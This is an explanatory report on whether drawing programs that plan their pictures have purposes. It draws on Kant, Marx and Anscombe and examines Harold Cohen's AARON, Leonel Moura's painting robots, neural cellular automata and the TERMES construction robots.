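# Whether a program that plans its picture before drawing has a purpose of its own

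## The question, and the words needed to ask it

A purpose is an end for which someone or something acts. People act for purposes, but philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether animals, organs and machines do too. Computer programs that draw pictures are a recent case. Some work out a picture before the pen moves, as did some versions of AARON, the program that the painter Harold Cohen developed to draw and later to colour. Others place every mark by a rule that depends only on what lies next to the pen, so nothing in the program represents the picture beforehand. It is natural to credit only the planning programs with a purpose. Whether that is right depends on what planning adds, and on two things that usually accompany it when people make something: checking the work against the aim, and choosing between options for a reason.

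### The bee and the architect

The old form of the question compares a bee with a human builder. In section 43 of the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant distinguishes art from nature. By "art" he means skilled making in general, including shoemaking, and he reserves the word for the work of "a will that places Reason at the basis of its actions". He grants that people like to call the regular wax cells of bees a work of art, but says this is only an analogy. As soon as they notice that no rational deliberation lies behind the cells, they attribute them to instinct and credit the art to the bees' Creator. But when people find a shaped piece of wood in a bog, they call it art, because its cause had conceived a purpose and the wood owes its form to that purpose.

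Kant then says that we should see art wherever a thing's cause must have contained a representation of it before it existed, "even in the case of the bees", although the cause could not have thought of the effect. It is hard to tell from the English whether he places this representation in the bee or in the Creator. If he places it in the bee, he is allowing that a maker can have a representation of its product and still not make art, because it does not think or deliberate. That would count against the view that planning alone is enough for a purpose.

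His definition of purpose, in section 10, is easier to use. A purpose is the object of a concept, so far as we regard the concept as the cause of the object. A house, for example, is a purpose when the idea of the house brings it about. He also allows "purposiveness without purpose", where we can make sense of a thing's form only by supposing that a will arranged it, though we do not claim that one did. A picture drawn by local rules may look like a case of this, but it stops being one for anyone who has read the rules, because the rules explain the picture without any will in the program. This leaves aside the will of whoever wrote the rules.

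The better-known version comes from Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), chapter 7. Marx concedes that the bee's skill shames many an architect, but he ranks the worst architect above the best bee because the architect raises the building in imagination before he raises it in reality. The test is whether the result existed beforehand in the maker's head, regardless of its quality. Marx adds that the worker realises "a purpose of his own", which governs how he works. Imagining the result at the start is not enough, because the worker must also keep his will in line with that purpose for the whole job, which takes closer attention the less he enjoys the work.

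Kant's test requires deliberation and Marx's requires foresight, and a maker can have either without the other. For example, a man may picture a shed and build it without weighing any alternatives, while a painter may have good reasons for choosing one blue over another but no image of the finished canvas.

Both passages assume that the bee fails. But Pappus of Alexandria, around 320 CE, credited bees with "a certain geometrical forethought", in a passage quoted in *Sub-cell scale features govern the placement of new cells by honeybees*. *Computational methods for the characterization of Apis mellifera comb architecture* describes modern hypotheses ranging from a blueprint that each bee inherits to order that emerges from many bees acting together. Some evidence favours emergence. In experiments reported in *Honeybee comb geometry emerges from local redistribution of angular space*, two misaligned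 tongues of comb met and left a seam of irregular cells. As the bees went on building, neighbouring cells evened out and the irregularity shrank, which doesn't require any bee to have an idea of the whole comb.

Other evidence is harder to explain as blind routine. *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?* (Gallo and Chittka, 2018) revisits a two-century-old experiment in which François Huber put a glass screen between a growing comb and the wall it was heading for. The bees took corrective action before they reached the glass. This is consistent with foresight, but also with a rule triggered at a distance by some cue from the glass. In a newer study, *Honeybees adapt to a range of comb cell sizes*, bees on foundations with 3D-printed cells of various sizes merged, tilted or layered their own cells to suit. The paper concludes that bees follow no fixed blueprint, but leaves open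 whether they hold some template of the outcome, which would take experiments designed for the purpose to test. The bee is therefore a doubtful example of a maker without foresight.

### Two programs, one picture

A hand-written program is a cleaner case because anyone can read all of its rules. Suppose two programs each control a pen on an eight-by-eight grid. Before drawing, the first program stores the whole board in memory as a table of sixty-four entries, each black or white. It then visits the squares in whatever order is quickest and fills the ones that are black in the table. The second program has no table. Its pen starts in a bottom corner, moves along the row, steps up one square at the edge and moves back along the next row, and so on to the top. If the square it just left is black, it leaves the current one white; otherwise it fills it. Both programs draw the same chequerboard,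 and nobody could tell from the sheets which program drew which.

Someone who thinks that only the planning program has a purpose can point to how we explain the marks. The planning program fills a given square because that square is black in its stored picture of the whole board. The local-rule program fills a square because of one neighbouring square, and the chequerboard it produces doesn't explain any of the marks.

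But the table in memory also came from somewhere. The planning program might have filled it in one entry at a time, using the same alternating rule. The program would then still be following a rule blindly, only in memory before on paper, and it is unclear why that would give it a purpose. Anyone who thinks planning matters has to explain what the table does for the program that marks on a sheet could not do.

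The local-rule drawing is not an accident, though. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026), a preprint on whether creativity requires intention, discusses a case from the philosopher Berys Gaut. Someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints, and the spill happens to make a beautiful and original painting. Gaut denies that this person was creative, because the painting was pure luck. The neighbour rule, by contrast, will produce the chequerboard every time, so the local-rule program is reliable, whatever it may lack.

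### Plan, foresight, rule, monitoring, choice

A plan, as the term is used here, is a stored representation of an outcome, or of steps towards it, that exists before the act and helps to cause it. The causal condition matters most. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. The two lists might match word for word, but only the shopper's is a plan, since it came first and guided the buying. A picture of a chequerboard in the program's manual is not a plan either, because no part of the program reads it.

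Foresight is representing a result before it exists, in a way that affects what one does. It overlaps with planning, but either can occur without the other. A plan can be a stored list of pen movements (right, fill, right, right, fill) that doesn't represent the resulting picture. A program with no stored plan for the drawing might still predict that its next stroke would run off the sheet, and so not make it.

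A condition-action rule is an instruction of the form "if this holds now, do that". In a local-rule system, such rules determine every act, and their conditions concern only what is nearby and present. The word "local" is needed because the planning program also runs on condition-action rules, such as "if the table has black here, fill the square". The planning program differs because its conditions refer to a stored representation of the outcome.

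Monitoring means comparing what one has done with what one aimed at, and correcting the difference. If the shopper's list has eggs on it and his bag has none, the shopping is wrong and he should go back for eggs, but the detective's list is itself wrong if it leaves out eggs that the shopper bought. Monitoring corrects mistakes of the first kind, so it needs something that serves as an aim, as the shopper's list does. It is open to question whether the evening-out of honeycomb cells involves any such thing.

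A choice is deliberate when the chooser represents several options and selects one for a reason that favours it. A program that lists three colours and picks one with a random number does not choose deliberately, because it has no reason to favour that colour.

Intentional agency is acting because of goals that one represents and pursues. Many writers on creativity require more. Pearson and colleagues report that these writers generally mean goals that the agent consciously represents and also desires. By that definition, current programs lack intentional agency unless they are conscious, regardless of how they work. Pearson and colleagues accept that generative AI does not meet this condition, but argue that creativity never required it. In this report, "intentional agency" does not require consciousness unless otherwise stated, because the weaker definition leaves more to find out.

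### Three uses of "intention", and one of "intentionality"

Anscombe begins her book by pointing out that we speak of intention in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates three of them with the writing of the entry itself. The writer (1) intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, which is an intention to do something later; (2) is typing the words intentionally; and (3) is typing them with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence, which is the intention with which he acts. Anscombe denied that the word is ambiguous between these uses, and Melamed (2020), in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*, reads her whole book as resting on the conviction that a single concept underlies all three.

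The uses matter here because Marx's architect illustrates only one of them. He raises the building in imagination before laying a brick, which resembles intending to do something later. The planning program at least has a complete table while its sheet is still blank, whereas the local-rule program has nothing comparable before it draws. To conclude that the local-rule program does nothing intentionally, or acts with no further end, we would also have to assume that acting intentionally depends on having first intended to act. People seem to be counterexamples, since they can wave an arm intentionally without having planned it.

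Philosophers disagree about how the different uses of "intention" are related. Donald Davidson at first explained the intention with which someone acts in terms of a desire and a belief that make sense of the action. He later saw that this did not account for someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. Most philosophers since then have treated intention as a mental state and used it to explain intentional action. On their view, we should look in a program for an inner state that functions as an intention.

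Anscombe argued that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and that calling an action intentional does not attribute some extra feature to it at the time. The question does not apply if the person answers "I did not know I was doing that", but it does if the answer is "For no particular reason". The same action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A painter may know that she is covering the canvas, for example, but not that she is using up the last of the blue. So the question "Is the local-rule program acting for a purpose?" is incomplete until someone specifies whether the action is being described as filling a square or drawing a chequerboard.

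Her test does not depend on speech in any simple way, so a program that cannot answer the question is not necessarily ruled out. She has a section on intention in animals, and Melamed is willing to say that a cat is lying in wait for a pigeon. This describes what the cat is trying to do and needs no testimony from the cat.

A case from the same book shows why foreseeing a result is different from acting for the purpose of bringing it about. A man whose job is to pump water into a house knows that the water will poison the people inside, but keeps pumping. He says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. By Anscombe's criterion, this answer does not make the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts it as something he does intentionally, though he neither intends nor desires the harm. But both accept that he foresees the deaths and isn't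 pumping in order to cause them. Similarly, a program could represent that a drawing will empty its ink cartridge, and even slow down because of it, without drawing in order to empty the cartridge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines "intentionality" as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, to represent them or stand for them. This is different from having an intention. Intentions do have intentionality, as do beliefs, hopes and hatreds, which is one reason the two are confused. Pictures and words also have it when people use them to convey what they think, so a picture of a dog can be about a dog without intending anything.

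The planning program's table is plausibly about a chequerboard, but that doesn't show whether the program intends to draw one. The table might be about a chequerboard only because a programmer reads it that way. Franz Brentano, who brought the notion of intentionality into modern philosophy, held that all mental phenomena have it and nothing else does. Anyone who agrees with him will object to the word "representation" in the definition of a plan. There the word has a weaker sense: a structure that stands in for a result and guides the steps towards it, whether or not a mind is involved.

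### Whether it has the structure, and whose purpose it is

People who ask whether a program has a purpose are often asking two questions at once. The first is whether the program has the structure of purposeful action, in which a represented goal explains what the agent does. The second is whether the purpose, if there is one, is the program's own or only derived, meaning that the program has it because a maker or user gave it.

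Marx's chapter contains both questions. The worker has "a purpose of his own", but the capitalist decides what he makes, controls the work and owns the result. Marx says that none of this changes the general character of the labour. The purpose is the worker's own in the sense that he represents the article and directs himself by it, even though someone else chose the article. Kant's discussion of bees also raises the question of ownership. He finds no deliberation in the bee, so he attributes the art to the Creator.

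Confusing the question of structure with the question of ownership produces bad arguments in both directions. "It plans, so it has purposes of its own" leaves the question of ownership unanswered. "A programmer wrote it, so it can't really be planning" uses a fact about ownership to answer the question of structure. By the same reasoning, an employee could not plan work that an employer assigns. The chequerboard programs show that the two questions need separate answers. If one programmer wanted a chequerboard and wrote both programs to get it, both have the same relation to that programmer's wish, but only one contains a plan.

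This report first examines structure, checking real systems for planning, then monitoring, then deliberate choice. It then turns to ownership. A hammer has a derived purpose, but nobody wonders whether it also has one of its own, because nothing in a hammer represents an end or works towards one. The question of ownership arises only for systems that have at least some of the structure, so it helps to know first how much they have.

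## How AARON planned, drew and coloured

The two chequerboard programs are invented, and real drawing programs rarely fall into two such clear types. AARON is a good real case because Harold Cohen, who started it around 1973 and kept rewriting it, wrote about its workings for more than thirty years. How much AARON worked out before drawing depends on the version and the part of the program.

Cohen often writes that AARON "knows" or "decides" something, as shorthand for the rules the program applies and the values it stores. The relevant questions are which values existed before the pen moved and whether they affected where it went.

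### Three hundred rules and no blueprint

In 1977 Cohen showed AARON drawing in museums in Kassel and Amsterdam. Almost every visitor first assumed that the "real" artist had made the drawings beforehand and fed them to the machine. Cohen corrected this assumption in *What is an Image?* (1979), explaining that AARON took no input from a user and had no stock of shapes to assemble. It began each drawing with an empty sheet and no memory of earlier ones.

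The main program consisted of about three hundred condition-action rules, which Cohen calls "productions". A rule's condition could test for up to five or six things at once, and its action could do any number of things, including passing control to another part of the program. Many rules did very little by themselves, and drawing a single line took twenty or thirty of them.

Cohen arranged the rules in levels, with the higher levels limiting what the lower ones could do. ARTWORK, at the top, controlled how the drawing started, when it stopped, and how dense the marks were in different parts of the sheet. MAPPING found space for each figure, and PLANNING determined what sort of figure it would be and how it would develop. Sometimes PLANNING specified a figure first and MAPPING then found room for it, and sometimes MAPPING found a gap first and PLANNING then selected a figure to put there.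 Further down, LINES set the two ends of each line in a figure, SECTORS divided the route between them into stages, and CURVES moved the pen.

PLANNING handled only one figure at a time. Cohen says explicitly that AARON had no plan for the whole picture, even in ARTWORK, the obvious place for one. He writes that no "homunculus" sat at the top holding a blueprint, and that no part of the program contained knowledge of what the drawing should turn out to be like.

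ARTWORK made some preliminary decisions that could later affect when and how the drawing finished. In a version Cohen was then completing, the program also "roughened" the sheet before drawing. It closed some areas to new figures so that the finished drawing would be crowded in some places and sparse in others. A figure already under way could still spread into the closed areas. This comes close to a plan, but it only restricts where figures can start and doesn't determine what they will be.

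### One closed figure, from rule to pen

Cohen gives a typical rule for how AARON starts a new figure. The program makes the next figure closed if the last one was open (a zigzag, for example), the drawing already has a certain number of figures, enough of those are open, and enough space is left. It then fills in details such as the number of sides and the rough proportions by weighted random choice within set limits.

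These details may be only an instruction to go some distance, turn, and repeat, rather than an outline. Cohen says that at the start of each stage the program knows "what the current intention is" but not what shape will result. The same cycle of moves can produce a compact form or a very long, thin one. The rules for the second stage then test the size and proportions of that form. They might divide it, shade it or put another form inside it, but some of these aren't possible if the form is too thin.

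To draw the boundary, LINES gives each line a starting point and an end point, with a direction at each, and specifies whether the line should be fairly straight, wiggly or strongly curved. Many paths would meet these conditions. SECTORS sets a "signpost", an imagined intermediate destination that should bring the line closer to its end, instead of choosing a whole path. CURVES then steers the pen towards the signpost, though the pen is not meant to reach it. Once the pen has gone far enough, control returns to SECTORS, which sets another signpost further on. Cohen compares the task to turning a car off a main road into a narrow driveway, which drivers do without working out the whole path in advance.

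The steering calculation determines how sharply the pen turns, based on the angle between its current heading and the direction of the signpost, and on the proportion of the original distance left to the end of the line. The sharpness of the turn and the size of the space allotted to the figure then determine how far the pen travels before the next calculation. It travels further between calculations on straighter stretches and less far near the end of the line.

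Other rules can interfere at any point. If a line is about to run into an existing figure, an avoidance rule overrides the current instructions. The program can also set aside a half-finished figure to do something that was not in the original specification.

PLANNING stored a figure's type but not the figure itself, and LINES stored a line's endpoints but not its path. But even CURVES steered the pen using a point it had not yet reached, so it is not strictly a local-rule system.

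### What the program could check

Cohen wanted museum visitors to watch AARON draw, so he built a "turtle", a small two-wheeled vehicle that carried a pen across a large sheet of paper. The turtle accumulated errors as it travelled, so he gave it a sonar system that located it to within about a fifth of an inch. The program sent the turtle a movement command rather than a destination coordinate, and the turtle then sent back its position. Unlike a machine replaying a fixed list of pen movements, the turtle could, Cohen says, find its way back to the right place and face the right way if someone picked it up in the middle of a drawing and put it down elsewhere.

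Paul Cohen, Harold's son and a computer scientist, gives a more deflationary account of this feedback. In 2023 Harold's studio manager found an early version of the line-drawing code on a strip of teletype paper, and Paul Cohen deciphered and reimplemented it. The code builds a line from short segments. Each segment departs from the direct route by a random angle, within a range that narrows when the pen is well off course and has little distance left. Without these deviations the line would be straight and need no correction. He concludes that the feedback responds to randomness the program itself introduced, not to the state of the image. His father had admitted as much in 1979, when he wrote that the simulation of freehand drawing was arguably there mainly to sustain an illusion.

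This seems right about lines on a screen. On the museum floor, however, the turtle also made errors that the program had not put in, and the program could use the sonar to correct them. But the sonar tracked only the turtle's position, and nothing detected what was on the paper, so the program would presumably have carried on if the pen had run dry.

For everything else, AARON relied on its own record of the drawing. This was mainly a grid of cells, 90 by 160 in the version Cohen was completing in 1979. A cell could record which figure occupied it and whether it contained a line, a junction, or unused space inside a closed form. The program used the grid to find free space and keep figures from overlapping. The composition therefore responded to the recorded state of the image, although the wobble in the lines did not.

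Cohen found it frustrating that AARON couldn't look at the picture as people do. It also had no way to tell whether one of its drawings was better than another. Cohen had never aimed for that ability, and he doubted that anyone could judge a "move" in art as one judges a move in chess. AARON could compare the pen's position with a signpost, or a proposed figure with the space available for it, but it had no intended drawing to compare with the actual one.

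### From a scribble to a posed figure

AARON began to plan more in 1980. According to Cohen's *How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden* (1988), until then the program had not planned what space a closed form would occupy. The form was just the result of a line returning to its start. Cohen had been studying how young children draw, particularly the moment when a round-and-round scribble moves outwards and becomes an outline enclosing the rest. He gave AARON an equivalent process, in which it first constructed a "core figure" internally and then drew a line around it.

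Around the same time, a colleague asked whether AARON could draw an animal. Cohen knew little about drawing animals, but he could supply a stick-figure diagram of one, which he let the program use as the core. He was startled by how closely the results resembled the rock drawings of the African Bushmen. When he added some information about the bulk of the body, they looked more like the cave art of northern Europe. He attributes this change of style entirely to the change in the hidden diagram. If he is right, the diagram passes the causal part of the test for a plan, because when Cohen altered it, the outline changed to match.

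By the late 1980s AARON was drawing people among plants. It began by selecting a "class" of picture, which listed the kinds of things the picture could contain and the order in which to draw them, from front to back. A class called for "some" people, which could mean any number from zero to four, so the program never set out to draw exactly three, despite the title of Cohen's paper, "How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden". The program also worked out each item in full detail before turning to the next, so it drew the first items without access to the class's later requirements. If the drawing left no room for something, the program could override the class.

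AARON planned individual figures much more thoroughly. It stored information about the parts of the body, their usual sizes, where the joints are, how far each joint can move, and how a body balances and gestures. Cohen explains that the program used this to build a stick figure that settled the pose, and then a fuller framework that gave the body some bulk. It then drew the outline, following the framework closely around a hand and more loosely around a thigh. The program still determined the exact course of the outline as it drew, since "no line is ever fully planned in advance", as Cohen writes.

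AARON planned the relations between figures less, and sometimes got them wrong. In the first of these drawings, people often stood on each other's feet because the program had found room for them on the flat picture without checking whether there was room on the ground. Cohen fixed this by having the program keep a floor plan of the imagined scene. It would allot a figure some space in the picture, project that space onto the floor plan, adjust it there, and project it back into the picture. Cohen called this a crude version of how artists plan.

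The figures themselves were still flat. *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter* (Cohen, 1994) compares them to cut-outs standing in a space. AARON followed a rule to draw a seated person's thighs short, without working out where the thighs were. From 1988 it posed its figures in three dimensions. Cohen measured points on the body from large medical illustrations of the skeleton, and one part of the program used these measurements to construct a figure in an imagined space. Another part then drew what was visible from a chosen viewpoint.

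Cohen wanted the program's top level to specify only a word such as "seated". He designed a structure that contained all the variables controlling posture, gave each a range of possible values, and tied the choice of values to the word. A seated figure's centre of gravity had to be above the backside, while a standing figure's depended on the feet. The lower levels then produced a particular figure that fitted the description. The plan for the pose therefore began as an abstraction, and the program filled in most of the detail later, before the pen drew the figure.

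Since AARON never erased anything, it had to draw the nearest parts first, and so it had to work out what would hide what. There were standard algorithms for this, but they required a description of surfaces, and AARON had only a cloud of points inside the body. Cohen wrote a large set of rules instead. He gives a simplified example for a figure that is more or less facing the viewer. Suppose that:

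- the left wrist is closer than the left elbow, and the left elbow is closer than the left shoulder;
- in the picture, the left wrist is to the right of the left shoulder and no higher than the right shoulder.

If a figure's left arm will cover part of the torso, AARON must draw the arm first. This is foresight in a fairly strong sense, because the order of the pen's marks depends on an overlap that so far exists only in the program's model of the scene.

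### Colour without sight

Colour took Cohen much longer. In *The Art of Self-Assembly*, Cohen (2009) says he lost two frustrating years by assuming that a program would have to work as an expert human colourist does. Human colourists, he argues, have excellent visual feedback but almost no ability to keep a detailed colour scheme in mind. They put a colour down, look at it, and adjust. AARON had no visual feedback, but it could store a complete colour scheme and keep it perfectly stable, so the scheme had to come from inside the program.

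AARON's way of working may not be so different from people's. Cohen told the psychologist Louise Sundararajan that he used to time his drawing students with a stopwatch. In the first five minutes they looked at the model about every thirty seconds, in the next five only two or three times, and in the third five once or not at all. *Mind, Machine, and Creativity* (Sundararajan, 2013) reports his conclusion that people draw what is in their heads and look at the model only to update it. His observation was informal and concerns how often the students looked at the model. They presumably kept looking at their own drawings, which AARON could never do.

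Cohen made progress once he realised that the brightness of a colour matters more than its hue, something he had been telling his students for years. He wrote rules for controlling brightness, and later rules for choosing groups of related colours, which he called "colour chords". By the end of 1992 he considered AARON a "modestly able colorist" on the screen. The program's grid now had a cell for each of the display's 1280 by 1024 pixels. Each cell referred to the part of the picture it belonged to, and the data for that part specified a colour. To colour the image, the program went through the cells row by row and looked up the colour for each.

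A painting machine then put the colours on paper. Cohen showed it at the Computer Museum in Boston in April and May 1995. In *The Robotic Artist*, a conversation for that exhibition, Cohen and Cohen (1995) describe a small robot arm that moved over a large flat table, picked up cups and brushes, and worked the taps on bottles of dye. Half a year earlier, Cohen had written that the machine would read files that AARON sent it. The colours therefore appear to have been settled before a brush touched the paper, although he does not say whether AARON sent the whole painting at once or in pieces.

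The brushwork needed planning too. A single leaf behind other leaves may show up as several separate patches that need the same colour. The program had to find these patches and plan how to fill each one, however irregular, while keeping a wet edge of dye moving forward whenever possible. Cohen expected to solve this in two or three weeks, but it took him most of a year. By October 1994 he could watch a simulation of the brush filling in shapes on screen.

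So AARON planned its painting most completely where it had no means of correcting it. Its complete planning therefore looks more like a substitute for sight than a sign of sophistication. This was risky because screens mix coloured light while the machine mixed dyes, and Cohen was not sure how well the program's ability with light would carry over to dyes. If a dye had come out too dark on the paper, AARON could not have detected it.

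Cohen later abandoned the long list of colour rules. By 2009, he had been using a different method for about three years. For each image, the program generates three high, three medium and three low numbers, and it may use only these nine values for lightness and saturation. A short script then determines how often to use each range. One script takes a high lightness and a medium saturation 70% of the time, a medium lightness and a low saturation 20% of the time, and high values for both the remaining 10%. Cohen kept a handful of scripts that gave good results, but he could never predict the result by reading one, and he could not write one to achieve a desired effect. Like a stored list of pen movements, the script is a plan that doesn't represent how the picture will look.

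### A later version with no grand plan

At the end of May 2009 Cohen delivered a version of AARON to the Carnegie Science Center in Pittsburgh, where it was to run for ten years. He immediately began another version, which he wanted to generate its own forms. Until then he had written the procedures for leaves, flowers and so on by hand, and he had become bored with recognising them.

The program builds the new forms from triangular cells. Each cell has a few points where other cells can attach, and different rules for attaching produce different forms. If each cell must attach to the most recent one, the result is a meandering tendril. If the program occasionally goes back and builds from an earlier cell, the result is something like a plant, or a cactus if the cells are wider. Once there are enough cells, the program traces the outer boundary of the mass and draws it with essentially the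 same freehand method it used in the 1970s.

Cohen says that this version has no discernible knowledge base and makes no decisions about how to proceed. All its rules are local and "there is no grand plan". He describes it as closer to a natural system than to an intelligent one, insofar as it acts with neither intelligence nor purpose. This was a few weeks' work, but by his account AARON did come to plan less. He judged the compositions comparable to anything the program had produced before. If so, viewers could not have told from the pictures that the planning had gone.

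One of his rules, however, is not local. New elements join others of their own kind until the colony is full, then start a new one in the least populated area of the image. To find that area, the program has to compare areas across the whole image. The rule is still not a plan, because it concerns what is already on the sheet and not what should eventually be there.

Cohen found the result troubling because he had spent half his life trying to make AARON more intelligent, and intelligence suddenly seemed irrelevant. In the same talk he credits all the earlier versions with knowledge and "some level of intelligence", but does not claim they had a purpose.

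### How far AARON planned its pictures

AARON therefore planned lines, figures and compositions to different degrees. Every version that worked with signposts planned a single line only in outline, since it had a destination but no path. AARON barely planned its figures in 1979, did so to a modest extent with the core figure in 1980, and clearly planned the posed bodies of the 1990s. While composing, it never had more than a partial plan for the whole picture, because each decision about what to include depended on the space that earlier decisions had left.

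If AARON completed a picture in memory before sending it to the painting machine, then the painting on paper was fully planned. But the picture in memory had itself grown one figure at a time, so someone who says that AARON planned the picture has to specify whether they mean the composing or the painting. The same difficulty arose with the chequerboard program that filled in its stored table by a local rule.

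Cohen did not think that any of this settled whether AARON thinks. In the 1994 essay, he writes that asserting or denying that machines think is easy, but of no use to someone who doesn't know exactly what the machine did. He imagines a critic arguing that programs cannot make art because art requires self-awareness and programs have none, and he replies that this is a definition, not an argument. Yet he also denies that AARON proves that machines can think, be creative or be self-aware. In his view, it proves that machines can do some of the things that people had assumed to require thought, and that would still require thought if a human did them.

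## Pictures made by local rules without foresight

Even AARON's simplest line-drawing rules steered the pen using a point it had not yet reached. Other systems make pictures without looking ahead. One way to see how they differ from planners is to disturb both as they make a smaller version of the chequerboard.

### One mark out of place

A program visits the cells of a five-by-five grid from left to right along each row, starting at the top. It follows one rule, which is to fill a cell unless the cell to its left or the cell above it is filled. Anything beyond the edge counts as empty. The first cell has no filled neighbour, so the program fills it. It leaves the second empty because the first is filled, fills the third because the second is empty, and so on along the row. Row 2 begins with an empty cell because the one above it is filled. After twenty-five steps, the grid is a chequerboard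 with thirteen filled cells.

A second program stores a list of those thirteen cells and fills each one without reading the sheet. On clean paper, the two programs produce the same picture. Neither program can erase. Now suppose someone marks row 1, column 2, which a chequerboard leaves empty, before either program starts.

```
Clean sheet,        Stray mark,         Stray mark,
either program      local rule          stored list

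X . X . X           X X . X .           X X X . X
. X . X .           . . X . X           . X . X .
X . X . X           X . . X .           X . X . X
. X . X .           . X . . X           . X . X .
X . X . X           X . X . .           X . X . X
```

The list program ends with one wrong cell, the stray mark itself. The local-rule program ends with fourteen. It leaves column 3 of the first row empty because the stray mark is next to it, so it fills column 4 and leaves column 5 empty. The error passes down to the rows below, though each row after the second has one more correct cell at its left end than the row above. In the last row, only the corner cell is wrong.

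The stray mark shows whether existing marks affect later ones, which is a different matter from whether a program contains a plan. It therefore doesn't show that the list program was trying to draw a chequerboard and the other was not. A third program, which fills a cell if its row and column numbers add up to an even number, stores no list and no picture. It too would end with only one wrong cell, because it never reads the sheet.

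The figure of fourteen also comes from comparing the sheet with a chequerboard, and nothing in the local-rule program refers to a chequerboard. The program applied its rule correctly to every cell. The person who wrote the rule probably foresaw the chequerboard and can call the spoiled sheet a failure. If they had typed the rule in just to see what would happen, the spoiled sheet would be no more a failure than the clean one.

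### Robots that react to colour

Leonel Moura, an artist in Lisbon, has built robots that paint in roughly this way. He took the idea from ants, which leave chemical traces that change what other ants do. Biologists call indirect coordination through changes to a shared environment "stigmergy". Moura explains in *A New Kind of Art* that he replaced the chemical with colour.

Leonel Moura's ArtSBot project used small wheeled robots, each with two felt pens and a pair of colour sensors pointed at the canvas. While the canvas was blank, the robots left spots of colour at random. When a robot detected colour, it classed the colour as warm or cold and went over it with the matching pen, which made the spot more likely to attract further marks. Moura's *Introductory note* describes the random marking as fading until it has practically stopped, while the feedback from colour takes over. The finished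 pictures had a few dense clusters of colour on a scribbled background.

RAP, the Robotic Action Painter, is a robot that works alone, which Moura made in 2006 for the American Museum of Natural History in New York. It has nine colour sensors in a three-by-three grid. It starts in a random mode, occasionally making a stroke on white canvas, and takes its random numbers from its compass readings. Once the sensors detect enough colour, RAP changes to a colour mode and only reinforces what it finds, using the same colour.

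Moura's earlier robots stopped when their batteries ran down or when he stopped them. RAP stops when its sensors detect a certain pattern, then moves to the bottom right-hand corner and signs the painting. Rhizome's *The Robotic Action Painter* reports that one work takes around 320 minutes.

The stopping rule, which Moura calls a "sense of rightness", is the nearest thing in RAP to an aim. But the pattern that triggers it covers only the patch under the sensors, so it can't represent the finished painting. RAP stops when it happens to come across the pattern, but doesn't steer towards it. If a visitor dripped red paint on the canvas, RAP would presumably treat the drip like any other red and add to it. Nobody could then count the misplaced marks, because there is no intended picture to compare them with.

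Moura insists that the robots have no prior plan or aesthetic target. He also argues that a system can be intelligent without any purpose, as long as it responds to a stimulus by changing itself or its surroundings. But he claims that the paintings belong to the robots, just as a book is the work of its author, not of the author's primary school teacher. Moura and Pereira, in *A New Kind of Art [Based on Autonomous Collective Robotics]*, describe the human's part as "making the artists that make the art". They support this claim about ownership partly by pointing out that the results are unpredictable, but the same is true of dice. Moura foresaw the kind of painting his rules would produce, though probably nobody foresaw any particular painting.

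### A lizard that grows back

The chequerboard rule handles damage badly, but some other local rules handle it well. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata: Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2020) trained a rule that grows a picture of a lizard from a single cell and can regrow parts that someone has cut away.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same rule, each according to its own state and the states of its neighbours. In this one, a cell's state is sixteen numbers. Three give its visible colour and one indicates whether it is alive. The other twelve have no fixed meaning, and cells can use them to pass signals. To update a cell, the program measures how each of the sixteen numbers changes across the surrounding three-by-three patch. It feeds the result, along with the cell's own state, into a small neural network with about 8,000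 adjustable parameters, which is identical for every cell. The cells do not update in sync, and at each step during training each one has an even chance of updating.

The researchers use the picture of the lizard during training. They start with one living cell, let the grid run for a random number of steps, and measure how far the result is from the picture. They then adjust the parameters to reduce the difference, and repeat. In their first attempt, some of the trained rules produced the right picture but did not maintain it if left running. Some patterns died out and others never stopped growing.

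To fix this, the researchers kept a pool of 1,024 grids and put the results of each training run back into it as starting points for later runs. The rule therefore had to grow a picture from scratch, keep a finished one stable, and repair a faulty one. They were trying to make the target an *attractor*, a state to which a system returns from many nearby states.

The researchers then tested three trained rules by removing half of the finished picture or cutting a square from its centre. The lizard regrew well, though its rule had not been trained to repair damage. Other rules can respond to damage by growing explosively, doing nothing or destroying the pattern. When the researchers erased random circles from some of the grids during training, the rules became much more robust, even to rectangular cuts, which were not part of the training.

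So a system can return to a definite picture after a disturbance without comparing anything with that picture at the time. The comparison took place earlier, in training. No part of the running program holds a copy of the lizard to consult, although someone watching the tail grow back might suppose that the program has an image of one and is working towards it. It is less clear whether the parameters and the signals between cells represent the lizard in some other form. The 8,000 parameters do carry information about it, since a rule trained on another picture grows that one instead. Each update is local, but signals can cross the whole grid given enough steps, so distant parts of the grid can eventually influence a cell.

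### Building robots that carry a map

TERMES is a team of small climbing robots, loosely modelled on termites, that build structures out of bricks. No robot is in charge, and the robots don't send each other messages. Even so, they belong in a different category from Moura's painting robots.

In *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014) set out to find low-level rules guaranteed to produce a given structure. They call this an inverse problem. Predicting what a given set of rules will produce is already hard.

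Petersen (2014) explains the procedure in *Collective Construction by Termite-Inspired Robots*. Before building starts, a separate program called a compiler turns a user's blueprint into a "structpath", a flat map that gives the final height of the stack at each site and shows one-way routes between sites. The compiler tries different directions for the routes, discards any arrangement that contains a loop or a dead end, and returns the first one that works. Some structures have no workable arrangement, so the robots can't build them.

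Every robot gets the same structpath. It collects a brick, climbs onto the structure at a fixed starting brick, and follows the arrows, keeping track of its position by its moves and turns. Where a stack is still too short, it checks whether adding a brick is safe. In the simplest case, where there is only one route, the previous site must already be higher than this one, and the next site must be level with it. This prevents the robots from building cliffs they can't climb or gaps they can't fill. If the conditions hold, the robot moves past the site, turns round and puts the brick on it. Werfel proved that robots following these rules can always finish any structure the compiler accepts.

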